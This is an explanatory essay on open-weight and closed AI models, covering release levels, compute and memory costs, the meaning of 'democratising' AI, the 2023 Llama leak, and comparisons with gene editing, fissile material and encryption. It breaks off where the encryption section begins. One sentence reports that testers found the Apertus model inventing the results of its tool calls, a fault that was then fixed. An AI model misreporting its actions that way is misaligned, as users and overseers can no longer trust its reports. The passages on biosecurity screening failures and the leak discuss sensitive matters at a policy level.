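# Access to large AI models: open releases, shared computing power and control over distribution

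## How large models are made, run and shared

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, software code and sometimes images by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Hardly anyone can pay that, so most people, firms and universities depend on what a few builders decide to share. Some builders keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it, while others post it online for anyone to download.

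### What a model consists of

A model of this kind is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. To answer a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. "Parameters" means all the numbers set during training. Nearly all of them are weights, and people in the field use the two words more or less interchangeably.

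No programmer writes these numbers. Training finds them, and whoever has them, along with suitable hardware and some mostly free software, has the model.

A large model's weights take up little storage space. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the common two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, but the *Kimi K3* model card lists them at four bits each, which reduces the total to about 1.4 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary external hard drive. A small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and fits on a memory stick.

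Kimi K3 is also a "mixture of experts", as most of the very large open models now are. Most of its weights are in blocks called experts. Each layer has 896 of them, and the network sends each token through only 16, so it uses about 104 billion parameters per token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need a different 16.

### Training, fine-tuning and running

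The weights start as random numbers. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next token in a passage of existing text. An algorithm then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. This process repeats with more text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens this way, according to its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

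A rule of thumb turns such figures into an amount of compute. If N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, then training takes roughly

6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

Of the six operations, two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter needs to produce a guess, and the other four are used to work out the corrections. The rule omits some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which matters more for long texts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. This would take too long on a single chip to be useful. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

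Published figures for the cost of making a large model vary enormously, partly because people count different things. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter flagship at $2.75 million. It assumes a price of $2 per hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip, which works out at about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The often-repeated $5.6 million for DeepSeek's earlier V3 model also comes from multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price. Neither figure shows what it would cost to set up a laboratory, hire the staff and run the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

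Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through several kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored by human raters or by an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use post-training to train models to refuse harmful requests.

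Fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than one per cent as much. A single outside experiment can use even less data. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on a new fine-tuning method, started from a partly finished Olmo 3 of that size and trained all the model's weights on about 209,000 pairs of better and worse answers. One run took about 40 GPU-hours, or five hours on an eight-GPU server, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent.

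That price is for one run by people who already knew roughly which settings to use. Ai2's own post-training took about nine days because the team ran each stage many times to find good settings. Changing how a finished model behaves can be very cheap, but a company that wants a better flagship can spend a great deal at this stage. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning and no new pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains across coding and office work.

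Running the finished model, called inference, takes about 2 × N operations per token, because its parameters are no longer being adjusted. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is around 98 billion operations, a trivial amount for a modern AI chip. At that rate, the model would have to produce about 100 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. But popular services process enormous numbers of tokens, and newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which multiplies the tokens needed for each reply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes pre-training as a large, infrequent investment and inference as a continuing running cost.

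Memory determines the minimum hardware needed for inference. To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs all its weights in the chips' fast memory at once, so a very large model needs many chips just to load. Although Kimi K3 can be stored on a spare drive, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators working as one machine, which amounts to a small data centre.

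### From fully private to fully open

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access between secrecy and complete publication, adapting an earlier scheme by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani. The levels are listed below, with newer examples where there are any.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing | The experimental OpenAI model that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025, unreleased at the time |
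| Hosted access through an app | Use the model in the provider's own product | Midjourney (image generator) |
| Hosted access through an API | Send requests from one's own software | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Have the provider train a variant on one's own data | GPT-5 (OpenAI), as of early 2026 |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and study the finished model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek), Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) |
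| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | Olmo 3 (Ai2), K2 Horizon (MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi) |

The big step in the table is the one to open weights. Above it, the model never leaves the provider's machines. A customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), and the provider can log, filter or refuse any request. The provider can also fix a flaw for all users at once. Even when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider does the training on examples the customer uploads and keeps the altered weights on its own machines. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor, restrict or repair other people's copies, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them.

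The last two rows include information about how the model was made as well as the finished model. Many models called "open source" don't include this. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay said in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source.'" The difference may hardly matter to someone who only wants to use a model, but it can determine which experiments researchers can run. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with the information they hold, compared six open-weight base models with their finished versions. For Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it could compare only the base and finished models. For Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus, it could follow the change step by step because the developers had also published the training data and a copy of the weights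 after each stage of post-training.

Fully open models tend to be smaller than the biggest open-weight ones. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. K2 Horizon, released in September 2026, goes up to 375 billion, and its makers published its weights, code, training data and methodology, according to the technology news site tbreak. It is still about an eighth the size of Kimi K3. Ranking models on a single ladder of openness is also a simplification, since a developer can share much of its code but disclose nothing about its data. The European Open Source AI Index therefore lists data, weights, training code, documentation and licences separately.

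A model can move between levels, or occupy several at once. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its apps and API in mid-July and published the weights on July 27. It did the same with K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the same model through its own API. Few people own 64 accelerators, so most users of a model this size will probably still use it as a hosted service, but open weights let them choose the host.

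### How release practice developed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had cost about $43,000 to train by Grogan's estimate. The company at first published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full weights in November, which made GPT-2 the standard example of a staged release. In June 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The company kept the weights private and gave approved customers access through an API, which earned it income and let it cut off abusers. Researchers outside the big companies responded in 2022 with BLOOM, a model of similar size that the volunteer collaboration BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer and published under a licence forbidding certain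 harmful uses. Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked within days. It released the next generation for general download that summer.

Open weights became a serious rival to hosted access in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In 2026 open models grew much larger, and most of the largest came from China. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, both had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*; Kimi K3 then had nearly twice as many. *China Focus* (2026), an enthusiastic report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites data from Hugging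 Face, the main site for sharing models, showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year. In October the French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. OpenAI and Google now have open-weight families too, but offer their most capable models only as hosted services.

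### What can be copied and what cannot

Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity to meet demand. A week later it released the model's weights publicly, which let others run it on their own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American before the release that this approach made sense because with open weights "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have already paid for.

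A model's weights can be copied without limit, so one person's download doesn't leave fewer for anyone else. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was downloaded about 410,000 times within a month of its release in September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a public index of open models. Computing power, however, is limited. A server can interleave requests from many users, but its capacity is fixed, and GPU time used by one person is unavailable to others.

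## What it means to democratise a model

Companies that sell hosted access and companies that give their weights away both say they are democratising AI. Microsoft has used the word for building AI into its products, and Stability AI, a London company, for letting anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four aims that people have in mind when they use it:

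- Wider use: more people can use AI systems.
- Wider development: more people can help to build, adapt and test them.
- Shared profits: the money that AI companies make reaches more people.
- Shared control: the people whom AI affects have a say in how companies and governments build, release and regulate it.

When researchers write about democratising a technology, they mostly mean giving more people access to it. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, searched the papers that leading machine-learning and language-technology venues had published up to November 2023 and found 213 that referred to democratising something. Three quarters of these gave no goal for democratisation, and 59 per cent didn't explain how it would come about. Among the papers that did give a goal, the most common was to let more people use a technology,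 often without expert knowledge. Subramonian and colleagues think researchers who use the term should either engage with theories of democracy or just write "access".

The four aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having it, but someone could repurpose it to find new toxins. If a citizens' assembly voted to let only licensed laboratories run the tool, the public would have more control over it, but fewer people would use it. Patients could still get the resulting medicines.

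A company can also share its profits without giving outsiders any access to its model. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues discuss, an AI company would promise to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of the world's economic output. The threshold might be 1 per cent, which is more than a trillion dollars.

Seger and colleagues put shared control ahead of the other three aims. They argue that wider access has no value of its own. It is good if the people it affects want it, and sometimes they prefer restrictions, as with certain medicines. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, likewise argue that democratising AI requires democratic governance, and point to two early attempts. Meta's Community Forums brought together representative groups from several countries to discuss how chatbots should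 behave. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 Americans helped to write the principles for an experimental model. Anthropic did this without publishing any weights, but it kept the final say, so the public had little control.

### Open weights, open source and collective governance

The term "open-weight" implies nothing about the training data or about what the licence allows. "Open source" is an older and stricter term from software, where it means that people may use, study, change and share a program, and that they get the code its programmers wrote. Nobody wrote a language model's weights, so it was unclear what the equivalent of source code would be. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the definition for software, published a separate one for AI in October 2024. It keeps the same four freedoms, including use for any purpose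 "without having to ask for permission", and requires the developer to provide three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model;
- "data information", which means a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Most of the argument has been about the last item. A developer must describe all its training data and tell people where to get whatever is public or for sale, but it doesn't have to hand over data that it can't legally share, such as medical records. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the main objection, that outsiders can't fully reproduce a model or check it properly without all the data. The organisation replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because privacy and copyright law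 often let a developer train on data but not pass it on. It adds that the definition of open-source software doesn't require full reproducibility either.

This reply has some merit. Developers can publish everything, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in ability. The reply is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model was trained on the questions in a test, because checking this requires the data itself, not just a description of it.

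Open Future, a European think tank, broadly supports the definition but has a different complaint. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, it calls the approach conservative and points out that the definition sets no standard for sharing weights. The Open Source Initiative does not specify a legal mechanism for sharing them because it isn't yet clear whether copyright covers weights.

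Many well-known "open" models do not meet the definition, even with its concession on data. When volunteers tested it, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-2 failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both.

Neither open weights nor open source gives outsiders a vote on how a model is governed. To address this, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom distinguished between open access, where anyone can take from a resource without rules, and a commons, where a defined community makes and enforces the rules. In the commons that lasted, most of the people affected by the rules could usually take part in changing them.

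By that standard, weights posted publicly online are closer to open access than to a commons. Copying doesn't use them up, but there may be too few people to host the files, document the data and deal with licensing disputes. A community can govern any of this collectively. Members of a data cooperative can decide together who may train on their records, and a research consortium can decide who may use its shared computing time or the documentation and tests its members maintain. None of these arrangements requires the resulting model to be public.

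### From available to usable

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that debates about openness tend to consider only whether a model has been published, although people also need the means to use what they have downloaded. They group these needs into resources (chips, electricity and money), technical usability (interfaces and the skill to run the model) and utility (whether the model is useful for what someone wants to do).

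For large models, the chips are usually the biggest obstacle, and the minimum number depends on memory:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision. The H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten of them for the weights alone.

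| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | H200s needed for the weights alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | None (fits on a laptop) |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 1, with almost no room to spare |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 16 | 352 GB | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB | 6 |
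| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 10 |

In practice the requirements are higher. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Holding them takes 12 H200s. A running model also needs working memory, much of it to keep track of the text so far, and Solaiman and colleagues put the total at around 20 per cent more than the weights. This brings K3 to about 1.87 terabytes, or 14 H200s. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, the practical minimum is two servers.

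vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, has a recipe for K3 on two H200 servers, though NVIDIA's deployment guide lists 32 of the chips. At the price of about $32,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues gave in early 2025, 16 H200s would cost roughly $510,000 before the servers and electricity. Newer chips have more memory, but even so, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300s. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size, as the cloud company Spheron notes in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

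People can shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, at some risk to its accuracy. Before the release of Apertus 1.5, the company OnPrem.ai tried this on both versions of the model. Xu and colleagues report that 8-bit weights worked almost as well as the originals. Storing most of the 70-billion-parameter version in 4 bits shrank it to about 53 gigabytes, so it could run on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. But when OnPrem.ai used a 4-bit format throughout the smaller version, including the layers that relate tokens to one another, the calculations produced values that weren't numbers.

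Running a model also takes skill. On K3's release day, vLLM could offer it only as a ready-made software package, because it depended on several unfinished libraries. Someone comfortable with servers could manage this, but most people couldn't. A chatbot's text box takes almost no skill to use. Good interfaces have enormously lowered the barrier for people outside the field, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, but they have also lowered it for malicious users.

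A model's usefulness varies from person to person. Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, not including Swahili. GPT-4's listed languages included Swahili, though OpenAI has never published the model's weights. For someone in Tanzania who wanted help with a letter, the closed model was probably more accessible.

Hosting companies can supply the chips and the skill. On K3's release day, seven of them offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Someone with a few dollars could use a model that costs half a million dollars to run at home. However, the host could see and refuse their requests, much as the provider of a closed model can.

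### Four cases

Kimi K3 is open-weight, not open source. Moonshot hasn't published the training data, and the licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls the model "open weight".

The release did quickly widen participation in development. Moonshot had published fast code for one of K3's unusual components, and the developers of vLLM built it into their program. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, then improved the code for an older type of chip, and within a day the vLLM team had tested and adopted the improvements. Inferact, a company that works with vLLM, trained a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to check. On 16 GPUs, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Inferact published the helper too, so anyone who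 runs K3 can use it. This work required access to very expensive hardware, but people could do it without being employed by Moonshot.

Apertus 1.5, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in October 2026, goes much further. Xu and colleagues write that the project makes its weights, data, code, training recipes and values open. The values are set out in a published charter of principles for how the model should behave, so someone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change. All the training data is public, and the licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

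People have to agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus, which fits awkwardly with the Open Source Initiative's phrase about not having to ask for permission. The organisation doesn't certify individual models, so there is no official answer on whether Apertus counts as open source. It seems close enough, especially as anyone who has a copy may pass it on under the Apache licence.

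Apertus also shows how much availability and use can differ. Anyone may repeat the training, but the main runs for version 1.5 took about 2 million GPU-hours, and they started from version 1.0, which had used several times as much energy to train. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, the version 1.5 runs would cost about $4 million. Running the model is much easier because the 8-billion-parameter version needs little memory. Whether it is useful depends on the task. Apertus does relatively well in smaller languages, including Romansh, but on one test of short factual questions, the smaller version gave false answers to about 71 per cent and the larger one to about 60 per cent.

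Outsiders had some influence on Apertus. A month before the release, fifteen organisations tested it and found faults that the project then fixed, including one that made the larger model invent the results of its tool calls. But the project still made the decision to release, which its own safety review could have blocked.

BLOOM did more to let outsiders take part in building a model. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on it for a year, coordinated by Hugging Face and funded by the French government, and the model worked in 46 languages. Yet it isn't open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because its licence forbids certain uses. The Initiative thinks BLOOM would probably pass if those terms changed. Participants in BigScience had drafted the restrictions themselves, so shared control led to narrower permitted use. BLOOM was also hard to run when it came out in 2022, since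 its 352 gigabytes of weights would have filled more than four of the largest GPUs then in common use.

A free chatbot with closed weights, such as the free version of ChatGPT, is the opposite of BLOOM in most respects. Users need only a phone and an internet connection, and it probably widens use more than the other three models combined. But users can't study or alter the weights, and they have no claim on the profits. The company can also limit their messages, exclude their country or replace the model without telling them.

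### Does publishing weights democratise AI?

Spelled out, the argument that it does runs like this:

1. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can use the model and build on it.
3. When more people can use a model and build on it, a few companies have less power over AI.
4. Taking power away from a few companies in this way is what democratising AI means.
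5. So publishing weights democratises AI.

Almost anyone can get published weights. K3's files would take nearly three days to download over a 50-megabit connection, and some developers ask for a name or a signature first, but anyone who has the files can give them to others.

Having the weights is enough to use a small model, but not K3, because the chips it needs are so expensive. People can rent the hardware or pay a host, but for an ordinary user this is much like using a closed model, since both involve sending text to a company's computers. K3 still offers a choice of hosts and the chance to stay with a version that no one can withdraw. Publishing weights therefore does widen use, though for the largest models the gain over a cheap or free closed service may be modest. The argument is much stronger for wider development. A closed provider allows only the changes it has decided to offer,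 whereas people with the weights can try things the developer never thought of, as Mishra and Inferact did.

The effect of open release on the big companies' power is harder to judge. A developer can't cut off or alter other people's copies, and its customers can leave for another host. But it still chooses what to train, which data to use and whether to publish the next version. The best models may also stay closed. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated from benchmark scores that K3 was four to five and a half months behind the leading American models when it appeared.

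Hosts earn revenue that would otherwise have gone to the developer, and businesses that run their own copies can save on fees. But this mostly moves money between companies that already own chips or can afford to rent them. Moonshot can also use its licence to bargain for part of the largest hosts' business. Sharing profits in Seger and colleagues' sense, where the wealth from AI reaches the public at large, would need something else, such as taxes or a binding promise to donate.

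People disagree most about what "democratising" means. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues reply that Mostaque was talking about spreading control over AI and left out who should decide whether to spread it. That question also applies to Stability AI, which was itself unelected.

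Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of control. Someone who downloads Apertus can retrain it to drop a principle they dislike, and no company can stop them. But this control over their own copy gives no say to anyone else whom the altered model affects, and nobody can recall the weights if the public later decides that the release was a mistake. Publishing weights therefore doesn't amount to shared control unless the people affected had some part in the decision to release them. This isn't an argument for closed models, since a company that keeps its model private has also made that choice without a vote.

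One could still defend the looser use of the word. People said that cheap 3D printers had democratised manufacturing, and few of them can have meant that the public had voted on it. Seger and colleagues worry that with AI the word suggests public approval that nobody has sought. They recommend "broad accessibility" when a speaker only means that everyone can get the model.

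## Why a model is easier to copy than a gene-editing tool

Governments that want to limit a dangerous technology usually look for some part of it that is scarce and hard to hide, such as enriched uranium, and control that. The case against trying this with a published AI model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is a file.
2. People can copy files cheaply, exactly and without anyone noticing.
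3. Someone who has a copy can use it without rare materials or skills.
4. Control over a model therefore ends when its developer publishes it.

Comparing models with four other technologies helps to test this. Gene editing and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) depend heavily on physical things. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, consists of files, as do the digital blueprints for 3D-printed guns.

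| | Published model | Gene editing and DNA synthesis | Fissile material | Encryption software | Gun blueprints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a further copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for a sequence, more for a working tool | About as much as the first | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the file |
| Loss of quality | None | None in a sequence, but living cells mutate | Doesn't apply | None | None in the file, but printed parts vary |
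| Physical inputs | From a laptop to a small data centre | DNA, chemicals, cells, a laboratory | Ore and an enrichment plant, or a reactor | Any computer | A printer and materials |
| Hands-on skill | Little for small models, server skills for large ones | A lot | A lot, across big teams | Little | Some |
| Visibility to inspectors | Low for the file, higher for large groups of chips | DNA suppliers see orders | High | Low | Low |
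| Can anyone recall a copy? | No | A stored sample yes, a published sequence no | Yes, if they can find it | No | No |

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to send a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

transfer time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, which many home fibre connections offer, downloading them takes 1.4 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 11,200 seconds, or a little over three hours. The 8 converts bytes to bits. At the same speed, a 4-gigabyte model that fits on a laptop takes 32 seconds.

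| Model | Size | At 50 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, 4 bits per parameter | 4 GB | 11 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Largest of the first Llama models, 16 bits | 130 GB | 5.8 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 2.6 days | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |

These are minimum times, because download speed also depends on how fast the sending computer can transmit, and K3's files are slightly larger than the weights alone, which adds about 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. People can also share the files on a hard drive.

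A copy of a model is identical to the original. A computer can check this by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each file. If even one bit has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. Unlike shrinking a model, copying it loses no information, no matter how many times people do it.

### The Llama leak

In February 2023 Meta released its first Llama models, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link was for BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

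Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), wrote that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the private download link that Meta had sent to the person behind the leak, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser used it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to download at that speed.

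Presser made the link public, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a complete copy of the models on a storage service with free downloads and changed a download script to fetch them from there. Presser assumes that thousands of people got the models this way.

Meta kept its release policy, saying that it balanced "responsibility and openness", and tried to get the copies taken down. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to the code-sharing site GitHub on March 20, named the repository that held Presser's script. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of the first. Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove a page, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a post on that site by the staff member osanseviero. Takedowns like these make a model harder to find, but they don't affect copies people already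 have on their own drives.

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain that the full model had become available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight", and that Meta should have expected this. They asked how Meta had vetted researchers, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They accepted that giving researchers the full model allows kinds of testing that closed systems don't.

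Presser thought Meta could probably identify the leaker, because each approved researcher seemed to have received a separate link. Identifying the leaker might have deterred others, but it couldn't undo the leak. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model that was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

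The leaked files were hard to use well at first. For several days people complained online that Llama was bad, and Presser traced the problem to poor default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly. Presser fixed the settings and shared the improved code. Others could then copy the fix without knowing what had been wrong. Hardware was also a smaller obstacle than people had expected. The largest version normally needed a server with eight A100 chips, but shawwn reported that it could run on a single A100, which cost about $2 an hour.

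### Gene editing and DNA synthesis

A gene-editing tool also starts as information, but very little of it. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses the protein Cas9 to cut DNA at a spot that matches a short strand of guide RNA. The cell then repairs the cut, and researchers use the repair to disable or change a gene. The part of the guide that matches the target is usually 20 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole sequence takes 40 bits, or five bytes. The gene for the most common version of Cas9 has about 4,100 letters, which is roughly a kilobyte. Kimi K3's weights are more than a billion times larger than that gene.

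Model weights are closer to a finished product than the design of a gene editor is, since a computer can run them as they are. The design is far easier to send than a large model, but to use it, someone has to obtain the DNA and the protein, get them into living cells, keep the cells alive and check that the right change has happened. This takes chemicals, cells, equipment and practice.

Scientists also publish protocols, or step-by-step instructions for experiments, but these leave a lot out. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) calls the missing part tacit knowledge. It ranges from details of a particular laboratory's set-up to the feel for a procedure that people get only by doing it. One of the paper's examples is a researcher in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who had a PhD in virology and the relevant protocols but still failed at a laboratory task, most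 likely because he lacked this knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) likewise stresses that information is typically an early stage in causing biological harm, and cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for the later stages.

Unlike a model, a gene editor requires each new user to have their own supplies and laboratory skill. Copying the DNA is easy. A laboratory that has the DNA for Cas9 can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and make plenty by the next morning. Some biological changes might also be as hard to recall as a published file. A gene drive, for instance, is an engineered change that offspring inherit more often than usual, so it could spread through a wild population after someone released a few animals.

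Those supplies give outsiders a chance to intervene. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company can compare the sequence in an order with a database of dangerous ones, and ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Suppliers don't always screen orders well. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), a set of slides for the California State Assembly by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, describes a test of the system. A customer using a pseudonym ordered DNA fragments that screening should have stopped. The customer falsely claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory work and had no reason to want DNA. Of the 38 suppliers that received the order, 36 shipped it.

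Better screening would help, and Sandbrink wants it to be universal. He thinks a list of known dangers won't be enough, because AI tools for designing proteins could produce harmful proteins that existing checks miss. He recommends developing checks that predict what a sequence does.

The skill barrier may also be getting lower. Esvelt reported that by May 2025, leading language models were beating experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Answering questions is different from doing the experiment, and in 2023 Sandbrink left open whether written advice could make up for inexperience at the bench. But some of what used to count as skill is clearly becoming information, and if an open-weight model contains that information, anyone who copies the model gets it too.

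### Fissile material

Of the four, fissile material is the least like a model. Nobody can copy it, and someone who gives away a kilogram has a kilogram less. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant, which is expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh the material in declared plants, seal containers, install cameras and notice when the records don't match what is there.

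Governments have had much more trouble containing nuclear information. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after another article on the subject appeared elsewhere. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the government would almost certainly have lost. Although secrecy had failed, readers still lacked the fissile material needed to build a bomb.

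### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Any computer can run encryption software, so it has no physical barrier of this kind. The American attempt to control encryption is the closest legal precedent for controls on published models.

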